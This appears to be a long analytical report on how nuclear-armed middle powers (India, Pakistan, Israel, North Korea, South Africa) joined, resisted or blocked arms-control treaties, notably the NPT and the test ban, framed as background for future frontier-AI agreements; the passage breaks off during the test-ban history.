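# How middle powers with nuclear weapons join or resist arms-control and technology regimes, and what this means for agreements on frontier AI

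## The states, the regimes and the ways of joining

A regime is the set of treaties, groups, guidelines and habits through which states govern one kind of dangerous weapon or technology. The central nuclear regime rests on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Five states built nuclear weapons outside its terms. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested its first weapon in 2006. South Africa built a small arsenal in secret, took it apart and then joined the treaty in 1991.

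Other regimes cover chemical weapons, nuclear testing, trade in sensitive goods, activity in space and, most recently, artificial intelligence. The last of these includes frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The five states have joined some of these regimes and not others. India lets international inspectors into its chemical plants but will not sign the nuclear test ban. Israel signed the test ban but stays out of the NPT. A hold-out is a state that stays outside a regime that needs its participation to achieve its aims, and a state can be a hold-out from one regime and a full member of another. The reasons for this pattern also matter for frontier AI, because governments that want working agreements on it will have to deal with some of the same states.

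### The five states

India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea together had about 510 warheads in January 2026, according to estimates in *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). That is about 5 per cent of the 9,745 warheads in the world's military stockpiles; the United States and Russia hold 83 per cent. None of the four countries publishes its numbers, so analysts infer them from the missiles, aircraft and submarines they can observe and from the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that each country has probably made. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) give the same total for each country in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a table that the Federation of American Scientists keeps current, and stress how uncertain these totals are. The two publications share their lead analysts,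 so their agreement is not an independent check.

India has about 190 warheads, and the number is growing. It can deliver them by aircraft, land-based missile and submarine. It has long kept warheads and launchers apart in peacetime, though Kristensen and Korda think it may now put a few on a single submarine that makes occasional patrols. Pakistan is its old rival, but China is increasingly the larger one, and India's newer long-range missiles appear to be meant for Chinese targets. India spent $92.1 billion on its armed forces in 2025, the fifth-largest military budget in the world, according to SIPRI data in Middle East Star's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026). Only Ukraine imported more major arms between 2021 and 2025. India launches its own satellites, shot one of them down in a 2019 weapon test and landed a craft on the Moon in 2023. It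 helped to found the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of states formed during the Cold War whose policy is to stay out of great-power alliances. Indian officials now speak more often of strategic autonomy, meaning the freedom to decide security policy without binding ties to a great power.

Pakistan has about 170 warheads. That number held steady through 2025, but the country kept accumulating material for more. Its aircraft and land-based missiles are well established, and its sea-based weapons are still being tested. Pakistan plans against India, its rival. In May 2025 the two fought their most serious conflict in decades, and India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) notes that both governments took care to keep the fighting conventional. Pakistan belongs to the Non-Aligned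 Movement, but China is its main arms supplier and has launched most of its satellites.

Israel has never publicly acknowledged that it has nuclear weapons. The usual estimate is about 90 warheads. Kristensen and colleagues base this figure on the number of Israel's delivery systems and on US intelligence estimates, although Israel has produced enough plutonium for 100 to 200 warheads. Its main rival is Iran. Israel is outside the Non-Aligned Movement and relies on the United States, with which it has no mutual-defence treaty. It exports advanced arms and launches reconnaissance satellites on its own rockets. In 2025 it stepped up construction at its nuclear research centre near Dimona, possibly on a new reactor to produce plutonium, though nobody outside the programme has confirmed the purpose.

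Estimates vary most for North Korea. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it has around 60 assembled warheads and enough fissile material for at least 90. According to a Reuters report carried by the Carnegie Endowment, South Korea's defence minister told lawmakers in August 2026 that the North was generally believed to have 80 to 120 warheads, a day after President Trump had put the number at 57. North Korea's rivals are South Korea and the United States, and its newest long-range missiles are built to reach the United States. It has also put satellites into orbit on its own rockets. Its foreign ministry declared in June 2026 that denuclearisation was "an irreversibly finalised matter." Xi Jinping had visited Pyongyang days earlier, and the joint communiqué did not mention denuclearisation, according to APLN's *Quarterly Nuke Memo* (2026).

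South Africa has no warheads. Its white-minority government built six in secret while fighting Soviet-backed forces in Angola, and dismantled them before joining the NPT. The country has had no nuclear-armed rival since. It joined the Non-Aligned Movement after the end of apartheid, makes and exports arms on a modest scale, and builds small satellites that other countries launch.

"Middle power" means a state with real military or economic weight that cannot set world rules alone. The label fits some of these countries loosely. India is large for a middle power, with the world's largest population and the fifth-largest military budget, after the United States, China, Russia and Germany. North Korea has a small, isolated economy, and nearly all its weight comes from its weapons. Diplomats often use the term for countries such as Canada or Australia that get results by patient work in international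 bodies, and only South Africa among the five resembles them. "Non-aligned" is also a loose label. North Korea belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement but has defence treaties with both China and Russia, and SIPRI (2026) lists it beside Russia as a party to the war against Ukraine. SIPRI counts six interstate armed conflicts in 2025, and India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea took part in four of them, so military restraint would have immediate drawbacks for these governments.

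Britain and France are also middle powers with nuclear weapons by this definition, but the NPT recognises them, together with the United States, Russia and China, as nuclear-weapon states. Messmer (2026), in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, calls these five the N5. The treaty sets a cut-off date, which gives states that already had a capability more rights than those that got it later. The distinction does not depend on the size of the arsenal, as Britain's stockpile of about 225 warheads is not much larger than India's. Britain and France never had to choose between their weapons and membership of the treaty, the choice that shaped the other five middle powers.

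### Four kinds of regime

A universal treaty is open to every state and legally binds those that join, though not always on equal terms. The NPT, for example, has two classes of member. The Chemical Weapons Convention has only one, and it comes closest to including every state. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections, counts 193 members and four countries still outside. The newest treaty of this kind is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, or nuclear ban treaty, which outlaws the weapons for all its parties and entered into force in January 2021 (Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, 2026).

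An export-control group is an informal club of supplier states that agree on which sensitive goods to withhold and from whom. The nuclear example is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has 48 member governments. Its members adopt guidelines by consensus, but the guidelines have no legal force until each government writes them into its national law. Each government also decides for itself on every export licence. The group takes no collective decision on any sale, according to its own description in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), a circular of the International Atomic Energy Agency. For a country that is refused goods, the effect can still resemble an embargo. According to the same document, almost all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside the agency's safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check that civil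 material is not used in weapons.

Governments can also issue a political declaration, a text they endorse without taking on a legal duty. They can agree on such texts quickly, but also ignore them easily, because declarations usually require neither parliamentary approval nor inspections. Messmer argues for them because states unready for a binding treaty may accept smaller steps, and because the officials who take part learn how the other side sees threats. Messmer also argues that promises about behaviour may have to replace limits on hardware, since inspectors can count missiles but a state will probably be unwilling or unable to hand over the code of a digital weapon system.

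The last kind is a club led by one great power, which drafts the terms, chooses whom to invite and offers access to something it controls. An example is the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for civil space exploration that the United States launched in 2020. Legally, the Accords are also a political declaration, so the kinds overlap. But a state that endorses an ordinary declaration mostly gains a say and some goodwill, while one that joins such a club also draws closer to the leading power.

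### Degrees of joining

A state usually joins a treaty in two steps. It first signs, which signals that it intends to join and, under general treaty law, obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It then ratifies, normally after domestic approval, and accepts the obligations in full. The two steps can come on the same day or decades apart. The Dutch government's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* record shows that Tonga signed and ratified that treaty on the same day in July 2026. Israel signed it in 1996, and The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) still listed Israel in September 2026 among the states that had not ratified.

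Acceding to a treaty means joining it in one step, without signing first, and carries the same duties as ratifying. States that join late generally accede. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that did not sign before the treaty took effect may accede at any time and is bound 30 days after it deposits its accession document, according to OPCW's *States Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention as at 16 June 2018* (2018). South Africa joined the NPT by accession.

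A state that is not a member of a group can also become an adherent by declaring that it will follow the group's rules. For the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it does this by sending a letter to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to the group's *Adherence* page, adherents gain no rights or privileges. Members do not check whether adherents comply. The group may brief adherents on changes to the control lists, but adherents have no vote on those changes. When a state applies to join, members consider whether it is an adherent, along with its ability to supply the listed goods, its export-control law and its standing in the NPT or an equivalent treaty. India and Pakistan have both adhered and applied, but neither has been admitted, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes to their absence from the NPT.

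Instead of joining, a government can abstain in a vote, mainly in the UN General Assembly, and so neither endorse nor oppose a text. A stronger option is to block a decision. Where decisions require consensus, any one participant can do this, so a state with little influence elsewhere has the same power to block as the largest. The conferences that review the NPT every five years decide by consensus, and the one that ended in May 2026 was the third in a row to close without a final document.

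The nuclear test ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states with nuclear technology have all ratified it, so any one of them can block it by doing nothing. CTBTO (2026), the organisation preparing the treaty's monitoring system, counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, but the treaty is not in force because nine of the 44 have not ratified it. Those nine include India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

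Finally, a state can leave a treaty. The NPT allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, and North Korea is the only one to have tried. A state can also retreat partway, as Russia did in 2023 when it revoked its ratification of the test ban treaty but remained a signatory.

### Membership in late 2026

The table shows where the five states stand on four universal treaties and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. "In" means the state is a full party or member, "signed only" means it has signed but not ratified, "adherent" means it has unilaterally declared its adherence, and "out" means none of these apply.

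| State | NPT | Test ban (not in force) | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear ban treaty | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Out | Out | In | Out | Adherent (2016) |
| Pakistan | Out | Out | In | Out | Adherent (2016) |
| Israel | Out | Signed only | Signed only | Out | Adherent (2004) |
| North Korea | Out (announced withdrawal in 2003) | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| South Africa | In (1991) | In | In | In | In (1995) |

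The entries for the chemical convention follow the Arms Control Association, which lists four countries outside it. Israel has signed the convention, but Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not. South Africa's date in the last column comes from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Participants* list. "Out" understates the four armed states' position on the nuclear ban treaty, since Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) classes all of them as opponents.

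India and Pakistan have identical rows, and they declared their adherence to the suppliers' guidelines on 9 and 18 May 2016. Israel signed two treaties about three decades ago and has ratified neither. North Korea's first entry is the only entry lawyers could dispute, because the other parties to the NPT have never formally settled whether its withdrawal took effect.

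## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: three states stayed out, one left and one disarmed to join

### The bargain of 1968 and the cut-off date

The NPT is an exchange of promises between the nuclear-weapon states and all other parties. The official text, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, commits the nuclear-weapon states in Article I not to transfer the weapons "to any recipient whatsoever" and not to help other states make them. The other parties promise in Article II not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in Article III they accept safeguards on their civil nuclear material. In return, Article IV confirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits every party, including the nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, though it sets no timetable.

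Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967 (English text reproduced in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1969). China qualified because it had tested in October 1964. India did not qualify because it could separate plutonium but had no bomb. Israel secretly built its first bomb in 1967, according to Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, an essay on an American history site. Even if Israel had built one earlier, it would have had to explode it before the cutoff to qualify.

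Changing the cutoff date is close to impossible. An amendment needs a majority of the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency at the time. Any one of the five nuclear-weapon states can therefore block an amendment that would let others join as nuclear-weapon states. A country that first tested after 1966 can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which means giving up its weapons.

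The treaty had large gaps in its early years. France and China stayed out until 1992, although the cut-off date favoured them. *India and the NPT After 50 Years* (Sarkar and Ganguly, The Diplomat, 2018) describes how hard American officials found it to bring in Japan and West Germany, the two countries both superpowers most wanted as members. Neither ratified until the mid-1970s.

### India's objections, 1965–68

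American officials expected India to be the next country to build nuclear weapons, according to declassified papers described in *On eve of NPT, U.S. knew India would go nuclear* (Varadarajan, 2008). The U.S. Department of State gave "the Indian problem" its own heading in an internal history of the treaty talks. India had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China exploded its first nuclear bomb two years later.

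India was one of eight non-aligned members of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty. In November 1965 the UN General Assembly adopted five principles that these eight had promoted. The treaty was to leave no loophole through which nuclear or non-nuclear states could spread weapons, balance the duties of both, be a step towards disarmament, have workable provisions and leave room for regional nuclear-free zones. The United States and the Soviet Union then negotiated largely with each other and their allies, and presented identical drafts on 24 August 1967 (Shaker 2016).

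V. C. Trivedi gave India's answer five weeks later, in a speech recorded in full in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967). He argued that new nuclear powers appear because the old ones keep building weapons. A treaty that stopped only the newcomers, he said, would treat the consequence and ignore the cause, and would give the nuclear powers "a licence" to go on producing. He wanted all states to stop making nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers would still have kept the bombs they had, so India was not asking for full equality at once.

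On inspections, Trivedi said India would accept any degree of control that applied to everyone. The superpowers had not yet written the draft's article on inspections, and he suggested that when they did, they need only leave out the words "non-nuclear-weapon States". India also wanted the treaty to allow nuclear explosives for peaceful work, which was its weakest demand because such a device is physically a bomb. A senior Indian negotiator, M. A. Husain, admitted this to the prime minister in a secret note of April 1968, according to *NPT@50*, Vinod Kumar's archival study for IDSA, a defence institute in New Delhi.

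The August draft mentioned disarmament only in its preamble. Trivedi said there was no balance "between a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other". India thought an ideal treaty would contain a disarmament programme, but knew the nuclear powers would refuse one. Trivedi therefore proposed a separate article, linked to the treaty's review conferences, in which they would affirm their resolve to disarm. The final text includes such an article, Article VI, but India rejected it as an "imperfect obligation with no sanction behind it". The superpowers had made some concessions to India on disarmament, but none on its demands for universal inspections or a halt to their own production.

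India's other main concern was China. Foreign Minister M. C. Chagla explained the problem to the lower house of parliament in March 1967, in the debate printed as the Lok Sabha's *Statement re. Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1967). India had no ally to protect it from nuclear attack, and it could build a bomb itself. Chagla said India would sign a treaty that met the UN's principles, but national security would come first. When a member compared the nuclear powers to Brahmins, he replied that India belonged to "an intermediate caste". One member asked for an assurance that the government would keep India free to build nuclear weapons, and another asked whether the new cutoff date of 1 January 1967 meant that China would count as a nuclear power.

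Meanwhile, the Indian government sought a security guarantee, sending L. K. Jha, the prime minister's secretary, to Moscow, Washington and London in the spring of 1967. A draft parliamentary answer in the Wilson Center Digital Archive says he went to exchange ideas on the security of a country with neither nuclear weapons nor allies. Jha reported that the US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, wanted to avoid any promise that would need fresh Senate approval. Jha had suggested that the nuclear powers make declarations which a UN resolution would then endorse, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, seemed to like the idea. In the Washington talks, the Indian side called the treaty "not saleable" in India as it stood, according to a record quoted in Frontline's *The nuclear guarantee episode* (2001).

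The eventual guarantee, Security Council Resolution 255 of June 1968, was weak. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain declared that they would act through the Council if anyone used or threatened to use nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear party to the treaty. Any permanent member could veto such action, and states outside the treaty got no promise. India and Pakistan, both then on the Council, abstained. A week earlier, the General Assembly had endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with India among the 21 states abstaining.

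### Pakistan ties its signature to India's

Pakistan voted for the treaty in 1968 but did not sign it, because India had not. The year before, President Ayub Khan had told a London newspaper that India was arming feverishly and that "we are being dragged into this race", Dawn reported. Later Pakistani governments offered to join the NPT together with India, or to accept full safeguards if India did the same. Successive Indian governments declined, because a deal with Pakistan would have left India facing China's arsenal without one of its own.

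Tying Pakistan's signature to India's had wide support among Pakistanis. In a survey summarised by the Fourth Freedom Forum, only 15 per cent of even those who opposed nuclear weapons favoured signing alone. If India signed as well, 95 per cent would have supported Pakistan's signature. Talat Masood, a retired general, later told The Express Tribune that Pakistan might still follow if India signed, but that India never would.

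Pakistan could be confident that India would refuse, so its offer carried little risk and is weak evidence of what Pakistan would have done had India agreed. Pakistani officials have since moved away from the offer and now rule out joining the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state. They complain more about exceptions for India. In 2011 Pakistan's UN ambassador attacked the "selectivity" of states that had exempted one non-member from the rules on nuclear trade, according to NTI's *Pakistan Nuclear Chronology*.

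### Israel neither confirms nor denies

Israel has complained much less about the treaty's unfairness. Since the 1960s its governments have repeated that Israel will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East, without saying whether it has any. The meaning of "introduce" came up in 1968, when Israel wanted to buy American Phantom aircraft and the Johnson administration wanted it to sign the NPT. Yitzhak Rabin, then ambassador in Washington, told American officials that a weapon nobody had tested or announced had not been introduced, so by his definition Israel could own nuclear weapons without breaking its pledge.

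When the Nixon administration reconsidered the matter in 1969, some officials wanted to hold back the aircraft until Israel signed. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, wrote in July that the United States might have to settle for keeping Israel's weapons from becoming an established international fact. Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir met alone on 26 September. Neither government has published a record of the conversation, so historians reconstruct the understanding from memos written before and after it. In their account, Israel would not test a weapon or declare that it had one, and Washington would stop pressing it to sign. American inspectors stopped visiting the reactor at Dimona that year. In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel did not intend to join the treaty.

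If Israel had joined, it would have had to disarm or lie to inspectors. Staying silent about its weapons let it keep a deterrent while giving Arab governments less reason to build their own. It also spared the United States an open challenge to a treaty Washington had just written. The arrangement has lasted more than half a century. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 145 to 6, with 30 abstentions, to reaffirm the importance of Israel's joining the NPT and opening all its nuclear sites to inspectors, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Israel and the United States voted against.

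### North Korea joins and leaves

North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985 under pressure from the Soviet Union, which had made membership a condition for supplying power reactors. The treaty gave North Korea 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement, but it took more than six years. One of its stated reasons for the delay was that the United States had nuclear weapons in South Korea, which it withdrew in 1991. The safeguards agreement entered into force in April 1992.

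The inspection dispute began within months. North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all at once, in 1990. Inspectors checked this by taking samples at its reprocessing plant at Yongbyon. One isotope of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the ratio of the two shows roughly when the plutonium was separated. The samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over about three years, and so might have produced more than it had declared. The agency asked to see two sites that seemed to hold waste from the separation, but North Korea called them military sites and refused. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection, its strongest tool, and its board gave North Korea one month to comply.

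On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave three months' notice that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the notice on 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, after talks with the United States. Under the Agreed Framework, which the two governments signed in October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium facilities under inspection, and the United States agreed to arrange two power reactors and to supply fuel oil in the meantime. The deal held back the plutonium programme for eight years but collapsed in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December.

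On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the treaty would take effect the next day. It argued that its 1993 notice had only one day left to run. Many other parties doubted that a government could revive a notice after nearly ten years, but the parties never ruled on the question. At a preparatory meeting that spring, the chair kept North Korea's nameplate so that delegations would not have to decide whether the country was still a member. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) still counts North Korea among the 191 parties.

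The inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration with a few samples, but other governments did little about it. The Security Council imposed no sanctions on North Korea for leaving the treaty, and took strong action only after the missile and nuclear tests of 2006.

### South Africa disarms, joins and discloses

South Africa made its own highly enriched uranium and used it in a simple bomb design that needed no full test. In 1977 a Soviet satellite detected test shafts that South Africa had drilled in the Kalahari desert, and American and Soviet pressure made it abandon the site. It later built six bombs and planned to hint at their existence, or reveal them to Western governments, if Soviet-backed forces threatened to overrun the country.

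By the end of 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba had agreed that Cuban troops would leave Angola and that Namibia would become independent. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon ordered the end of the programme. Technicians melted down the uranium cores and destroyed the bomb components and most of the design papers. De Klerk later said that the threat had gone and that the weapons had become an obstacle to better foreign relations. Some historians suspect that the white government also wanted to avoid leaving a bomb to its successors, but most of the files that could settle this are gone.

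South Africa acceded on 10 July 1991, after several of its neighbours had joined. The treaty required it to declare its nuclear material but not its past weapons work, and the government did not disclose the bombs. Inspectors began with a list of enriched uranium and had to find out whether it was complete. De Klerk told parliament in March 1993 about the six weapons and an unfinished seventh.

The agency then added weapons specialists to its team. Since the bombs no longer existed, the inspectors mainly checked the uranium. They used the enrichment plant's daily operating records to calculate how much weapons-grade material it could have produced, and compared the result with the actual stock. The two figures did not match at first, but the gap narrowed as the inspectors learned more about how the plant had run. They also compared dismantling records with the surviving parts, interviewed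 former staff and watched workers fill the Kalahari shafts with concrete. South Africa let them go wherever they asked. In September 1993 the agency reported that it had found no sign that the declared inventory was incomplete or that any weapon remained.

That finding is limited because accounts for a plant that ran for more than a decade have a margin of error, and South Africa had destroyed much of the evidence before anyone could examine it. The inspectors' confidence also depended on a government that wanted them to succeed. The agency used similar methods in North Korea, where the government did not want them to succeed, and could establish only that the declaration was wrong.

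South Africa's record gave it unusual influence two years later. The treaty had an initial term of 25 years, after which its parties had to decide whether to extend it permanently or for fixed periods. The five nuclear-weapon states wanted a permanent treaty. Many non-aligned governments preferred fixed periods, because a treaty that could lapse gave them leverage over disarmament. South Africa, by then under a democratic government and a member of the Non-Aligned Movement, instead supported permanent extension but proposed tying it to a set of principles on disarmament and to stronger reviews. Its proposal became the basis of the compromise, which the parties adopted without a vote.

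The parties also adopted a resolution supporting a Middle East without weapons of mass destruction (The Astana Times, *NPT Nuclear Talks Enter Final Stretch in New York*, 2026). Other parts of the package called for a test ban and for talks on a treaty to stop the production of bomb material (IDSA, *NPT Review Conference 2026*). For India, Pakistan and Israel, the extension kept the cut-off date in force indefinitely.

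### Did discrimination cause the refusals?

The NPT does discriminate. Prasad (2026), in a paper for an Indian military think tank, describes it as a treaty that aims to include everyone while reserving a privilege for a few. But historians of India still disagree about whether this discrimination was India's real reason for staying out or an excuse.

Kumar argues in a study for IDSA that India's stated objections to the treaty were an excuse. The study relies on three papers from April 1968, which show that the government had already decided not to sign. In a note to the prime minister (Husain 1968, in *NPT and Security Assurances*), Husain lists the "publically stated" objections. According to Kumar, Husain conceded that one of them, the failure to limit existing arsenals, did not really fit a treaty about the spread of weapons, but thought India should keep making the argument to "justify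 our decision not to sign NPT". Husain also advised against proposing amendments, which might commit India to signing, and against stressing the threat from China, because the nuclear powers could respond with better guarantees and because stressing it would strengthen the domestic lobby for a bomb.

The final *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Haksar, 1968) went further, telling the delegation to vote for any improvement on disarmament and then explain that it did not go far enough. Haksar, the prime minister's adviser, added that "it is safe to predict that they will not". India had prepared its reply to every concession and was no longer bargaining.

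These papers are strong evidence about April 1968 but weaker evidence about the years before. In March 1967 Chagla still said that India would sign a satisfactory treaty, and in September Trivedi was still proposing changes to particular articles. India's decision may have hardened because it did not get those changes. Kumar says that the study covers how India presented its refusal and does not examine the reasons for it.

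Other historians put security first. In *The Making of a Non-Aligned Nuclear Power*, Sarkar (2015) concluded from Indian, American and French archives that India's regional insecurity and quarrels with Washington were too great for it to sign. Sarkar and Ganguly add that India wanted freedom of action between the superpowers and China. They think the tour of foreign capitals in search of a guarantee served partly to win public support for refusing to sign.

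Mukherjee (2022) defends the opposite view in *India and the International Order of the Cold War*, which compares how well material interest and status explain India's conduct in nuclear negotiations from the 1950s to 1969. India kept supporting non-proliferation after China's test, when its security had already worsened. It turned against the treaty once the superpowers' draft closed the group of recognised nuclear powers. Mukherjee argues that India did so because it had lost equal standing, and that this loss also led to its costly test of 1974.

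The timing fits both Mukherjee's explanation and the security explanation, because the draft that limited nuclear weapons to the states that already had them would also have barred India from ever matching China's bomb. Indian officials' private statements are better evidence for Mukherjee's explanation. *Memorandum from McKeown to Plimsoll* reports that in October 1967 a diplomat named Jain argued at length to an Australian official that the treaty was discriminatory by nature. Haksar's top-secret paper makes the same complaint and compares the NPT with the peace treaty with Japan, which India had refused to sign years earlier because it was unequal. Officials who saw the charge as mere cover would have had little reason to repeat it to their own prime minister. Still, Haksar wrote those passages partly to keep the decision in line with India's established foreign policy, so they may be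 less candid than they seem.

Other countries' choices show that unequal terms were neither enough to keep a state out nor necessary for a refusal. Japan and West Germany faced the same terms as India and joined, with American protection. France and China stayed out for more than two decades even though the treaty favoured them. Pakistan offered to sign if India did, although India's membership would not have made the terms more equal. South Africa joined when its security improved, on terms that had not changed since 1968.

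India's concerns about security and discrimination are hard to separate, because the cut-off date gave China a permanent right to a weapon that India would have had to renounce for good. The security guarantee on offer did not make up for that. India already had strong security reasons to hesitate, and the unequal terms probably made it more reluctant to join. It later accepted chemical weapons inspections under a treaty with the same rules for all members, which suggests that equal terms matter to it. But India had far less at stake in chemical weapons, so this does not show that it would have signed an equal nuclear treaty in 1968.

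### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and, for the third time in a row, failed to agree on a final text. The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran, whose safeguarded nuclear facilities the United States and Israel had attacked. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the US delegation insisted on naming Iran in the text, while Iran refused and objected that an earlier passage condemning the attacks had been dropped. The last draft still had one paragraph in brackets, meaning it was unsettled, which said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

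The president of the conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft to the delegates, so neither side had to formally block it. The United States then proposed adopting only the part about improving future reviews. Russia and China objected, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also lists Iran as objecting.

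Viet had already cut the text from 13 pages to 8 to try to get agreement. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five nuclear-weapon states worked together, despite their quarrels, to remove specific commitments on disarmament. The draft also lost a passage on keeping human control over nuclear weapons and, apparently because Russia objected, the paragraph on North Korea's weapons. South Korea's delegate regretted that the draft could not convey "even a simple message" about those weapons. Elbahtimy, who watched the last day, thought that by then even many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer much cared whether the draft passed (*The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, 2026). The New Agenda Coalition, made up of South Africa and five other states that press for disarmament, blamed the inflexibility of the nuclear-weapon states.

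The failure of the 2026 conference leaves the treaty's legal duties in place, and the next conference will meet in 2031. In November, an article for the UN's disarmament research institute found that the parties were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy (Khotcholava, 2026).

The parties' request to states outside the treaty has hardly changed. In a preparatory paper for the conference, the United Nations recorded their call for these states to join "without further delay and without preconditions, as non-nuclear-weapon States". For India, Pakistan and Israel, that means disarming first, as South Africa did, but without the improvement in security that preceded South Africa's decision. The parties offer them no intermediate status and no guarantee in return. The attacks on Iran make it even harder to persuade them, because two nuclear-armed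 states, one of them outside the treaty, attacked a member that was under inspection.

India nevertheless has an interest in the treaty's survival. *Memo from New York* (2026), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, summarises Sanaa Alvira's argument that the NPT puts at least some pressure on China to limit its arsenal. India has also built much of its reputation as a responsible nuclear power on following the treaty's norms voluntarily, and that reputation will count for less if the norms weaken.

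## The test ban and the fissile material cut-off: blocking by consensus

India could not stop the NPT by staying out of it. It has much more power in the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that succeeded the Eighteen-Nation Committee, because the Conference can do nothing without the consent of every member. India used that power in 1996 against a nuclear test ban. Pakistan has used the same power since 2009 to prevent talks on a ban on producing material for bombs.

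### How one member can stop the Conference

The Conference has 65 members, including all nine nuclear-armed states. In a March 2022 decision reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the members called it the world's "single multilateral disarmament negotiating forum" and acknowledged a "longstanding impasse" in starting any negotiation.

The consensus rule covers procedure as well as treaties. Each year the members must adopt an agenda and then a programme of work, which sets up committees and defines what they may negotiate. A committee's mandate lapses when the year's session ends, even if its work is unfinished. A government that dislikes a negotiation can therefore block it by withholding consent from the programme of work each year, without having to defeat a treaty. The presidency rotates among the members, and the president cannot overrule anyone.

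The consensus rule exists because states will not discuss their own weapons in a body that can outvote them, and a disarmament treaty without the armed states would achieve little. But the Conference on Disarmament has not negotiated a treaty since 1996. In February 2024, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told its members that their deadlock was unacceptable, according to Global Issues' *Deadlock over disarmament 'not acceptable'* (2024). Its agenda for 2026 still includes nuclear disarmament, preventing an arms race in space and security guarantees for states without nuclear weapons.

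### India turns against its own proposal

Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, called for a "standstill agreement" on nuclear testing in 1954, weeks after an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated inhabited Pacific islands. A test ban slows an arms race because a government can rarely trust a new warhead design it has never tested. A 1963 treaty, which India joined, banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but the nuclear powers went on testing underground. The Conference on Disarmament began negotiating a complete ban in January 1994.

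India's support for the test ban had weakened by 1996. The NPT's parties had extended their treaty indefinitely the year before, and India feared a second permanent division between the five nuclear-weapon states and everyone else. In January its ambassador in Geneva, Arundhati Ghose, submitted three working papers. One would have kept the test ban from taking effect until every party had committed to eliminating all nuclear weapons within ten years, according to *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), a history of the talks by a campaigner and researcher who followed them in Geneva. India argued that a ban without such a timetable would freeze the arsenals at very different levels. The five had conducted about 2,000 tests, compared with India's single test in 1974.

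India also objected that the draft banned only nuclear explosions. The nuclear powers could still run computer simulations and subcritical experiments, in which ordinary explosives compress plutonium without setting off a self-sustaining chain reaction. Outlook India reported that India wanted to remove the word "explosion" so that the ban would cover laboratory tests too. France and China were still testing during the talks, and Ghose pointed out that they justified some of those tests as a way to gather data for later simulations. The complaint was reasonable, but nobody had a practical way to verify a ban on computer calculations.

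According to a Conference on Disarmament meeting record, the United States replied that five paragraphs of the preamble connected the treaty with disarmament, and that the underlying duty to disarm came from the NPT. India was unlikely to accept that answer because it had rejected the NPT. The preamble was also weak, because the nuclear-weapon states agreed to mention "constraining" the development of new weapons only as a result of the treaty, not as its purpose.

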